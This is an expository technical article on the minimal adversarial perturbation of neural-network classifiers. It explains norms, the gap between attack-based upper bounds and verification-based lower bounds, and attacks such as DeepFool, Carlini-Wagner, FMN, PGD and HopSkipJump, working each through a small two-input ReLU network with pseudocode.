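# The minimal adversarial perturbation: bounding it from above with attacks and from below with verification

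## The smallest input change that flips a prediction

The minimal adversarial perturbation of an input is the smallest change that alters a classifier's prediction. A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The classifiers that matter most here are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier's prediction changes. The size of the minimal perturbation measures how fragile the classifier is at that input.

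Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trace the problem to spam filtering before deep learning, where a sender changes a message until the filter lets it through. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed it for deep networks. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a hardly visible change that altered the prediction. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, each with 784 grey pixels valued from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. With random noise of standard deviation 1, the classifier still got about half the digits right, although they were hard for a person to read.

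The smallest change that flips a neural network's prediction is hard to compute exactly, so most work uses attacks to find upper bounds on its size and proofs to find lower bounds. Both require a precise definition of the quantity they bound.

### Scores and margins

A classifier with K classes computes K scores, f_1(x) to f_K(x), for an input x and predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network these scores are the logits, which the final softmax step turns into probabilities. The softmax keeps their order, so the logits alone determine the prediction.

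Let c be the class that the classifier predicts for x. For any rival class j, the margin is the difference

g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

At x, every margin is positive. As the input moves, the prediction flips when one of the margins falls below zero. At exactly zero the two classes tie, and papers differ on whether that counts as a flip. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2017) counts it as one. This is convenient because the smallest change then usually puts the input exactly on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two scores are equal. If a tie doesn't count, the input must move slightly past the boundary.

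Here "margin" means a difference between scores at one input, whereas for support vector machines it means the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary. Turning the score difference into a distance takes work.

### Four ways to measure a change

The altered input is x + δ, where δ is the change. The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The literature mostly uses three norms, along with a count of altered coordinates called ℓ0, which is not strictly a norm. The last column of the table gives the size, under each measure, of adding 0.1 to every pixel of a 784-pixel image.

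| Measure | Size of δ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one coordinate | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes (ordinary distance) | 2.8 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 |
| ℓ0 | number of coordinates changed | 784 |

A radius of 0.1 is therefore sizeable in ℓ∞ but almost nothing in ℓ1, so a distance means little unless its norm is given. The norm also affects how the minimal change is spread across features. According to Hein and Andriushchenko, ℓ∞ changes are small and affect every feature, ℓ1 changes are sparse and in the extreme case alter only one, and ℓ2 changes fall in between, spread out but still localised. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but acknowledged that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

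For any perturbation δ, the ℓ∞ norm is at most the ℓ2 norm, which is at most the ℓ1 norm, so the minimal distances under these norms follow the same order.

### The definition

The minimal distance ε*(x) is the solution of an optimisation problem:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that f_j(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for at least one rival class j.

This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong class counts. In the targeted version, we choose a class t in advance and look for the smallest change that makes the classifier predict t. Szegedy and colleagues started with the targeted problem. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image x that makes the classifier predict a chosen label l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They called computing it exactly "a hard problem" and approximated it instead. Two years later, in *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) stated the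 untargeted ℓ2 problem without pixel limits and called the size of the smallest change the robustness of the classifier at x.

Any input that flips the prediction flips it to one of the K − 1 rival classes, so the untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances to those classes. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they saved time by sampling 100 targets. Sampling still gives a valid upper bound, because the closest adversarial example among 100 classes is still an adversarial example. But a lower bound has to cover every rival, because one left out could be the nearest.

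Making class t outscore class c can take a smaller perturbation than making t the top prediction, because a third class may outscore both. For example, an image perturbed from "cat" towards "dog" may be classified as "fox" on the way. The distance at which the margin g_t reaches zero is therefore a lower bound on the targeted distance for t, and may be strictly smaller. The two distances have the same minimum over all rival classes.

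Many inputs also have limits on their values. An image classifier, for example, receives pixel values from 0 to 1, and a change that leaves this range does not produce a real image. Hein and Andriushchenko write these limits as a set C that must contain x + δ. This constraint can only remove candidates, so it can raise ε*(x) but not lower it. A lower bound proved without the constraint therefore still holds with it, but an adversarial example outside C gives no upper bound on the constrained distance.

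*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses the true label and measures the distance to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. An input that is already misclassified therefore has distance zero, which applies to a fifth of the inputs if the classifier has 80% accuracy. Fawzi and colleagues use the predicted class instead, so their distance is positive for those inputs too. This choice can noticeably change the average distance over a test set.

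The name also varies. Tjeng and colleagues write "minimum adversarial distortion". Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, prefer "adversarial distance". Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use the "critical ε", the largest size of change that provably cannot cause a misclassification. In principle the largest safe size and the smallest unsafe one are indistinguishably close, but in a search that tries only certain sizes, they differ by at least the spacing between those sizes.

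### Why a yes/no test is enough to find the distance

Much of the literature never mentions ε*(x) and is about whether any adversarial example lies within a fixed radius ε. Answering this question for every ε is equivalent to finding ε*(x). An adversarial example within radius 0.1 is also within 0.2 and every larger radius, so as ε grows from zero, the answer switches from "no" to "yes" only once, at ε*(x).

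If we know ε*(x), we can answer the yes/no question for any radius by comparing that radius with ε*(x). Conversely, we can use answers to the yes/no question to estimate ε*(x) by bisection. We start with an interval from zero to the size of any known adversarial perturbation, and repeatedly ask the question at the interval's midpoint. A "yes" makes the midpoint the new upper end and a "no" makes it the new lower end, so each answer halves the interval. An interval of width 2 shrinks below 0.001 after eleven questions.

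Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used this bisection in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, with a threshold of 0.001. They got the yes/no answers from Reluplex, a verifier, which is a program that tries to decide whether a prediction-changing input exists within a radius. Reluplex is sound, meaning that it never declares an input robust when it is not, and complete, meaning that with enough time it always reaches an answer. Each call took a lot of computation, so they used a strong attack to set the initial high end as close to the true distance as they could. Bosman and colleagues run a variant that tests several radii in parallel and can stop a query early once another answer has made it unnecessary. Bisection lets them use whichever verifier suits the network.

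With a tool that is not both sound and complete, bisection can bound the minimal perturbation from only one side. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an experiment on ten MNIST images that used a separate search for each bound. For the upper bound, the yes/no tool was projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps along the slope of the network's loss. For the lower bound, it was a set of relaxations, which are simplified descriptions of the network that allow fast proofs. On networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the proved lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from PGD. On networks trained for provable robustness, the factor was below 1.5. The true distances lie between the two bounds, but how much of the gap comes from weak attacks and how much from loose proofs cannot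 be determined from this experiment.

### What an attack shows and what a proof shows

Suppose an attack finds a change of size 0.3 that flips the prediction. The size of the smallest such change, ε*(x), is then at most 0.3, however crude the attack was. Anyone can check this by running the classifier on the altered input. Now suppose a verifier produces a certificate, a proof that no change of size up to 0.1 alters the prediction. Then ε*(x) ≥ 0.1, and no future attack can succeed with a smaller change. The gap between the two bounds is 0.2. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both kinds of bound formally and note that any successful attack supplies an upper bound, while a lower bound is not easy to find.

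A failed attack or a failed proof does not bound the minimal perturbation. When an attack finds no adversarial example within a radius of 0.2, there may be none, or the attack may have missed one. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that attacks can give over-optimistic assessments on badly behaved networks for this reason. When a verifier fails to prove robustness, the input may still be robust, because the verifier may have run out of time or used an approximation too coarse to settle the case.

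The directions of these bounds are easy to get backwards because the same results are used to calculate two other common quantities. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every change within a fixed radius. Worst-case loss is the highest loss anywhere within that radius, where loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce and is high when the classifier does badly.

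| Evidence | Minimal distance ε*(x) | Robust accuracy | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | upper bound | upper bound | lower bound |
| Certificate | lower bound | lower bound | upper bound |

Attacks bound robust accuracy from above, because each successful attack rules out one more input, and certificates bound it from below. The directions reverse for loss, where attacks give lower bounds and certificates give upper bounds, because the worst case is the highest loss but the smallest distance. The loss of any altered input within the radius is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, even if the prediction doesn't flip, so an attack that gives no bound on distance still gives one on loss. Tjeng and colleagues classify training methods by which bound on the worst-case loss they reduce. Adversarial training reduces a lower bound, and certified training reduces an upper bound.

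### Linear classifiers, where a formula gives the answer

For one family of classifiers no search is necessary. Take two classes and a margin that is linear in the input, g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and w·x is the sum of each weight times its coordinate. A change δ moves the margin to

g(x + δ) = g(x) + w·δ.

To bring it to zero, w·δ must equal −g(x). How negative can w·δ get for a δ of a given size? The dual norm answers that. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives the standard definition: the dual norm of w is the largest value that |w·δ| takes over all δ of size at most 1. A change of size ε can therefore lower the margin by ε times the dual norm of w and no further. Setting that product equal to the margin gives

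ε*(x) = g(x) / (dual norm of w).

The argument proves both bounds, and they are equal. No smaller change flips the prediction, which gives the lower bound, and the δ that attains the largest value is itself an adversarial example, which gives the upper bound.

The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. The function g(x1, x2) = 1.5 − 0.5·x1 − x2 has a margin of 1.5 at the origin and weights (−0.5, −1).

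- In ℓ∞ one divides by the sum of the absolute weights, 1.5. The distance is 1, and the best change moves every coordinate by the full amount in the harmful direction, to (1, 1).
- In ℓ2 one divides by the length of the weight vector, √1.25. The distance is about 1.342, and the best change runs straight at the boundary along the weights, to (0.6, 1.2).
- In ℓ1 one divides by the largest absolute weight, 1. The distance is 1.5, and the best change spends everything on the most influential coordinate, to (0, 1.5).

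With more than two classes, the formula applies to each rival class, with the difference of the two weight vectors in place of w, and the smallest result is the minimal distance. For ℓ2, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the inputs that share a prediction as a region with flat faces, one for each rival class that borders it. The minimal perturbation is the straight line from the input to the nearest face. The formula ignores limits on valid inputs. If the best change would push a pixel below zero, the true distance is larger, and the formula gives only a lower bound.

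The linear case also explains why the predictions on the digits were so robust to random noise. A minimal ℓ2 change lies entirely along w. A random change in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along w, and the rest doesn't affect the margin. Fawzi and colleagues proved that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to √d. For a 784-pixel image, √d is 28.

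### A network small enough to solve by hand

Neural networks are not linear, but many are linear in pieces. Their commonest nonlinear step is the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The following network has two inputs and two ReLUs, and with it one can compare every method's bound with the true distance. The inputs may take any value. Class A has the score 1 + 0.5·x1. Class B has the score ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) + ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5). The margin of A over B is

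g(x1, x2) = 1 + 0.5·x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5).

At x = (0, 0), both ReLUs receive −0.5 and output zero, so g = 1 and the network predicts A. We want to find the distance from x to the nearest input where g reaches zero.

In ℓ∞ the changes of size up to ε fill a square with corners (±ε, ±ε). A ReLU of a linear function is convex (it bends upwards), and g is a linear function minus two of these, so g is concave. Every point in the square is a weighted average of the corners, and a concave function at an average is at least the average of its values. So g is lowest at a corner, and only four points need checking. At the two left-hand corners, (−ε, ε) and (−ε, −ε), both ReLUs stay at zero and g = 1 − 0.5ε, which reaches zero at ε = 2. At (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε), once ε exceeds 0.25, one ReLU outputs 2ε − 0.5 and the other outputs zero. That gives

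g = 1 + 0.5ε − (2ε − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5ε,

which reaches zero at ε = 1. In ℓ∞, then, ε* = 1, and the nearest adversarial examples are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The ℓ2 ball is a disc and has no corners, so that shortcut doesn't work. Instead, one can split the plane into four pieces according to which ReLUs are active (have positive input). On each piece, g equals a linear function, and the formula gives the distance from the origin to the line where that function is zero.

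| Active ReLUs | g on that piece | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 + 0.5·x1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| first only | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 − x2 | 1 | 1.342 | 1.5 |
| second only | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + x2 | 1 | 1.342 | 1.5 |
| both | 2 − 1.5·x1 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The formula measures the distance to a whole line, but only the part of the line inside its piece counts. Here each line has a nearest point inside its piece, so the smallest entry in each column is the true distance. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 distances are both 4/3, at the point (4/3, 0). Moving to that point changes only x1, so the ℓ0 distance is 1.

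The choice of norm changes both the minimal distance and the nearest adversarial example. The ℓ∞ solution, (1, 1), has an ℓ2 length of 1.414, so in ℓ2 it is further away than (4/3, 0), which has a length of 1.333 but lies outside the ℓ∞ square of radius 1. The next-closest points in ℓ2, (0.6, 1.2) and (0.6, −1.2), are less than one per cent further away than (4/3, 0). If x1 could not exceed 1, they would be the nearest adversarial examples, and the distance would rise from 1.333 to 1.342.

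The first row of the table is misleading. It describes the piece that contains the origin, which is the only piece we can learn about from the slope of g at the origin. That slope points left, towards (−2, 0), where the margin reaches zero. This point is an adversarial example, but its distance from the origin is twice the minimum in ℓ∞ and one and a half times the minimum in ℓ2.

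## Finding an upper bound with an attack

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on ε*(x), and a better attack gives a smaller one. Most attacks follow a gradient, which is the list of a function's slopes, one for each input coordinate. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

### Nearest flip or highest loss

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two families. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that flips the prediction. Fixed-radius attacks look for the change within a given radius ε that raises the loss most.

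*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains why the fixed-radius problem is easier than the minimum-norm problem. If a step leaves the allowed ball, a simple projection moves it back to the nearest point inside. A minimum-norm attack must instead change the prediction, and no simple projection exists for that constraint.

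A fixed-radius attack suits a claim about one radius, such as "this classifier resists changes of up to 8/255 per pixel". For claims about several radii, a minimum-norm attack usually takes less computation. It returns one distance per test input, and the fraction of distances above any ε is an estimate of robust accuracy at that ε. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that a fixed-radius attack needs a new run for each new ε.

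### DeepFool

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the minimal perturbation. DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies that formula to a network as if the margin were linear around the current point. With two classes and the ℓ2 norm, each step is

x_new = x − g(x) · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂²,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient of the margin. The step goes to the nearest point at which the margin would be zero if its slope stayed the same. The slope usually changes on the way, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient and steps again until the prediction flips. In ℓ∞, the step instead moves every coordinate that has a nonzero slope by the same amount, g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₁, in the direction that lowers the margin.

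With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the step for every rival class and takes the shortest. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that it usually needs about three steps, each requiring two passes through the network per class. The steps often end exactly on the decision boundary, so DeepFool finally lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

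On the example network, DeepFool reaches the boundary in one step, but which part it reaches depends on the starting point. DeepFool normally starts at the input, here (0, 0), and the table adds two other starts. Sizes are distances from the origin and leave out the extra 2%, because a tie counts as a flip here.

| Start | Gradient of g | ℓ2 step ends at | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ step ends at | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
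| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | (−0.5, −1) | (0.76, 1.12) | 1.354 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | (1.333, 0) | 1.333 | (1.333, 0) | 1.333 |
| True minimum | | | 1.333 | | 1 |

At (0.4, 0.4), only the first ReLU is active, the margin is 0.9, and the absolute slopes add up to 1.5. The ℓ∞ step therefore moves both coordinates by 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and reaches (1, 1), one of the two nearest adversarial examples.

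From the origin, DeepFool follows the misleading leftward slope to (−2, 0) and stops. The resulting bound, ε* ≤ 2, is correct but twice the true ℓ∞ distance. Nothing in the run shows that the bound is loose, since the attack converged in a single step and changed the prediction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the minimal perturbation, although they found that its perturbations were very small in practice. A second weakness is that each step is the shortest from the current point, so the steps can add up to a longer perturbation than necessary. For example, the ℓ2 step from (0.4, 0.4) ends at (0.76, 1.12), the nearest boundary point to (0.4, 0.4), but the nearest point to the origin on the same line is (0.6, 1.2).

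### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

Carlini and Wagner made the distance part of the objective. In the untargeted ℓ2 case, their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, m(x + δ)),

where m is the smallest of the margins over all rival classes and c is a positive constant. The second term is a penalty that disappears once the prediction flips, which leaves only the distance to reduce. For a targeted attack, the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score takes the place of m.

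Whether the search reaches the boundary depends on c. On the example network, a search from the origin with c = 4 moves left and stops at (−1, 0), where the margin is still 0.5, because going further would increase the squared distance more than it would reduce the penalty. The search first reaches the boundary when c = 8, at (−2, 0). If it starts from (0.4, 0.4) instead, c = 2.4 is enough, and it reaches the boundary at (0.6, 1.2), a distance of 1.342 from the origin.

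If c is too large, gradient descent at first moves toward changing the classification without limiting the distance, and it often ends with a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c that succeeds. In their tests on MNIST, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The right c must be found separately for each input. Rony and colleagues found that the best values on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. To compare penalties, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search over c with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image.

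"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven penalties, and the best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers are trained on and that earlier attacks had mostly used. Its gradient is tiny near the original image, where the network is confident, and grows exponentially as the input moves away. If the constant that weights the penalty against the perturbation's size is large enough to start the search, it is far too large near the decision boundary. A difference of logits changes much more evenly, so one constant can work for the whole search.

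The attack keeps pixels between 0 and 1 by searching over a new variable w and setting each pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for every w. It also restarts from random points no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far, to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum, which would give a looser bound. On the example network, such restarts would find the right-hand side of the boundary.

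### Crossing the boundary and shrinking the radius

Later attacks avoid the search over the penalty constant c. ALMA, which Brau and colleagues describe, adjusts c during a single run. DDN, FAB and FMN use no penalty.

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) works in ℓ2. It starts with a radius of 1. At each step it moves along the gradient of the loss and rescales the total change to exactly the current radius. If the current point is adversarial, DDN multiplies the radius by 1 − γ, and if not, by 1 + γ, where γ is a small constant. Near the boundary the radius alternately grows and shrinks, and each pair of updates multiplies it by 1 − γ², so it slowly decreases. On the example network with γ = 0.05, the radius grows for fifteen steps before the point crosses the boundary at (−2.08, 0), then shrinks by 0.25% every two steps. Rony and colleagues used DDN to attack 1,000 ImageNet images in under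 10 minutes. Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours and found larger changes on average.

Croce and Hein's "fast adaptive boundary" (FAB) attack modifies DeepFool to stay closer to the original input. At each step it approximates the boundary by a flat surface, as DeepFool does, and finds two points on that surface: the one nearest the current point and the one nearest the original input. It then moves to a weighted average of the two. The closer the current point is to the surface, the less weight the second point gets, because the approximation is only reliable near the current point. Each time the classification flips, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and continues the search.

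In the example, starting from (0.4, 0.4), this pulls the search along the boundary from near (0.76, 1.12) towards (0.6, 1.2). The search then stays there, because every neighbouring boundary point is further from the origin. The true ℓ2 minimum, (1.333, 0), is on a different piece of the network. FAB can reach it with a random restart. After finding (−2, 0), FAB would restart on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, half the best distance so far. Both ReLUs are active on about one seventh of that circle, and a restart there leads to the exact minimum.

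FMN, for "fast minimum-norm", extends DDN's changing radius to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. According to Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, DDN's rescaling to an exact size gets in the way under other norms, especially sparse ones, because it keeps the search from exploring nearby changes. FMN shortens a change only when it exceeds the radius. It also replaces cross-entropy with the margin, and estimates the first radius from the slope. A version without optional features looks like this, where q is the dual of the norm p and m is again the smallest margin:

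```
FMN(x, p, K):
    δ ← 0;  ε ← 0;  best ← none
    for k = 1 to K:
        m ← smallest margin at x + δ
        v ← gradient of m at x + δ
        if m > 0:                              # prediction unchanged
            if best is none:
                ε ← ‖δ‖_p + m / ‖v‖_q          # distance if g were linear
            else:
                ε ← ε · (1 + γ_k)
        else:                                  # prediction flipped
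            if best is none or ‖δ‖_p < ‖best‖_p:
                best ← δ
            ε ← min(ε · (1 − γ_k), ‖best‖_p)
        δ ← δ − α_k · v / ‖v‖_2                # step that lowers the margin
        δ ← projection of δ onto changes of size ≤ ε
        δ ← clip(x + δ) − x                    # keep the input valid
    return x + best and ‖best‖_p, or "no flip found"
```

The step sizes α_k and γ_k shrink during the run, so the search settles on the boundary instead of jumping across it. FMN can also start from an input of another class, in which case it runs ten steps of binary search to find a point near the boundary before the main loop. When FMN starts at the origin of the example network, it sets its first radius to 1/0.5 = 2 and moves left to (−2, 0), making the same mistake as DeepFool. From there, no small move along the boundary reduces the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation.

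### Fixed-radius attacks and bisection

The simplest fixed-radius attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It takes one step,

x + ε · sign(∇loss(x)),

which changes every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, PGD, starts at a random point inside the ball and takes many smaller steps of this kind, projecting back into the ball whenever it leaves. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, give the ℓ2 versions, which divide the gradient by its ℓ2 length instead of taking signs.

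FGSM is fast but gives loose bounds. For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest ε at which FGSM fooled it on 90% of images. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, FGSM's perturbation averaged 12% of the image's ℓ2 length, while DeepFool's averaged 2.3%.

PGD's results depend on its step size. Large steps can jump over a narrow region of adversarial examples, and with small steps PGD may run out of iterations before finding one. Auto-PGD (APGD) adapts the step size to the number of iterations available. In the experiments of *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), PGD with a fixed step size soon stopped improving, while APGD continued to find higher losses. The same paper introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes APGD.

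A fixed-radius attack becomes a distance estimator through bisection over ε. The version below uses PGD in ℓ∞:

```
PGD(x, ε):
    repeat for each random start:
        δ ← random change with every coordinate in [−ε, ε]
        δ ← clip(x + δ) − x
        for n = 1 to N:
            if x + δ gets a different prediction: return δ
            v ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
            δ ← δ + α · sign(v)                # α is a fraction of ε
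            δ ← clip each coordinate of δ to [−ε, ε]
            δ ← clip(x + δ) − x
        if x + δ gets a different prediction: return δ
    return none

DISTANCE(x, best, tolerance):                  # best: any known flip
    low ← 0;  high ← ‖best‖_∞
    while high − low > tolerance:
        ε ← (low + high) / 2
        δ ← PGD(x, ε)
        if δ is not none:  best ← δ;  high ← ‖δ‖_∞
        else:              low ← ε
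    return x + best, high
```

When PGD succeeds, the upper bound becomes the measured size of the change, which may be smaller than the allowed radius ε. How often it is smaller depends on the software. Siedel and colleagues found that every PGD variant in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular library, continued after the prediction flipped until it had used the whole budget. They got tighter bounds by applying one small PGD step at a time from the original input and stopping at the first flip. They also ran a second attack and kept the smaller result for each input.

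The variable `low` is only the largest radius at which PGD failed, so it is not a lower bound on the distance. On the example network, suppose PGD always starts at the origin and the known flip is (−2, 0). At ε = 1, PGD moves left to (−1, 0), where the margin is 0.5, and fails. It fails the same way at every radius below 2, including 1.5 and 1.75. After eleven rounds, the search ends with an interval less than 0.001 wide just below 2, although the true distance is 1.

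Random starts fix this problem here. PGD reaches (1, 1) or (1, −1) from any start in the square of radius 1 where exactly one ReLU is active. These starts make up 7/16 (44%) of the square and all others fail, so ten independent random starts would all fail with a probability of about 0.3%. For an image with thousands of coordinates, the fraction of starts that succeed is unknown and may be tiny.

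Bisection also takes more computation than a typical minimum-norm run, which uses a few hundred or a thousand gradient computations per input. Eleven rounds of bisection with ten starts of 100 steps each take up to 11,000.

### Attacks from 2024 to 2026

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) removes the bisection by turning APGD into a minimum-norm attack called APGD_min. One run of APGD_min replaces a series of APGD runs at different radii. The attack sets its first radius from the margin and the margin's slope, as FMN does, then shrinks the radius after each success and expands it after each failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far.

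Scionis and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. On 17 networks trained to resist attacks, their procedure repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack tightened the bounds most per added query. The final bound for each input is the smallest distance that any chosen attack found. The table shows how the procedure divided 12,000 queries per input.

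| Norm | Share of the queries |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 71%, PDPGD 27%, FMN 2% |
| ℓ1 | APGD_min 75%, PDPGD 22%, FMN 2% |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 51%, ALMA 25%, APGD_min 24% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD_min 62%, PDPGD 29%, FMN 8% |

PDGD and PDPGD are penalty methods that update the perturbation and the penalty weight together, and σ-zero is an attack designed for ℓ0. The shares also reflect how much an attack gains from restarts. In ℓ∞, FMN ran only once, with 1,000 queries, but the procedure included that run even in its smallest ensemble. The pattern is still a reasonable guide to which attack to try first in each norm. DDN, which was also in the pool, is no longer on the ℓ2 list.

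Other work improves attacks' settings or the way they measure distance. *HO-FMN* (2024) optimises FMN's hyperparameters and starts with an infinite radius, so that the radius doesn't restrict the first steps. *MiniFool* (2025), an attack for physics data, scales each feature's change by the uncertainty of its measurement. A shift well within measurement error then counts as small, whatever its size in raw units. It takes more computation than many other attacks. Its results are not ordinary ℓ2 distances, so they can't be compared with the bounds above.

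In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited how much three ℓ1 attacks, including FMN and APGD, could change any single coordinate. Without such a limit, ℓ1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few coordinates. Projecting onto all the constraints at every step raised attack success by up to 88 percentage points compared with running the ordinary attack and clipping its result. Clipping at the end removes part of the change when the search can no longer compensate in other coordinates. The same applies to limits on pixel values, which is why the FMN and PGD listings enforce them inside the loop.

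One of their results also shows how much an attack can miss. On an ImageNet classifier called ViT-B/16, APGD succeeded on 67.25% of images when each coordinate could change by at most 4/255, but on only 63.5% without that limit. Every change that satisfies the limit was also allowed without it, so the search without the limit must have missed some adversarial examples.

### When only the predicted class is available

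All the attacks described so far need the network's weights, or at least its gradients. Someone testing a commercial service may get back only a label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to search for a minimal perturbation from labels alone, under the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

HopSkipJump starts from any input that already gets a different prediction, however far away, and bisects the line between it and the original until it is almost on the boundary. Then it repeats three steps:

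1. It adds many small random changes to the boundary point and records which ones give a flipped prediction. It adds up the directions that flip, subtracts the ones that don't, and divides by their number. The average points roughly along the margin's gradient, towards the flipped side.
2. It moves in that direction, trying a long step first and shortening it until the new point is still on the flipped side.
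3. It bisects the line from the new point back to the original input, to return to the boundary at a smaller distance.

The Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method, also took random steps but discarded any that made the input no longer adversarial. HopSkipJump uses the results of both kinds of step and needs far fewer queries, which matters when a service charges per query or limits how many can be made.

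Suppose HopSkipJump starts from (2, 1) on the example network, which predicts class B there. The first bisection towards the origin stops at (1.333, 0.667), an ℓ2 distance of 1.491 from the origin. Both ReLUs are active at that point, so the estimated direction is close to (1, 0). A step of length 1.491 to the right, followed by another bisection, ends at (1.333, 0.315), at a distance of 1.370. Further rounds approach the true minimum at (1.333, 0). Here an attack that uses only labels does better than one with full access to the gradient, because it starts on the far side of the boundary and never uses the misleading slope at the origin. However, a start at (−3, 0) leads straight to (−2, 0), which gives a looser upper bound of 2.

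Chen and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about the smoothness of the margin, the version with exact gradients converges to a stationary point, where the line to the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. The points (−2, 0), (0.6, 1.2) and (1.333, 0) all have that property, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence to the nearest boundary point.

### The last bisection and the saved input

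An adversarial example found by any attack is often slightly past the boundary. A final bisection along the line back to the original input removes the excess and needs one prediction per halving. If scores are available, FAB's version of this search is faster. It interpolates linearly between the margins at the two ends, tests the point where the interpolated margin is zero, and repeats on the shorter interval. On the example network, the points (0, 0) and (1.6, 1.6) have margins of 1 and −0.9. The first guess is (0.84, 0.84), where the margin is still 0.24, and the second is exactly (1, 1).

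The margin can cross zero several times along such a line. Brau and colleagues, who estimate distances by searching along the gradient from the original input, modified plain bisection because it may return a crossing other than the nearest one. Any crossing still gives a valid upper bound. A search along this line cannot change the direction of the perturbation, so it could not get from (−2, 0) to (1, 1).

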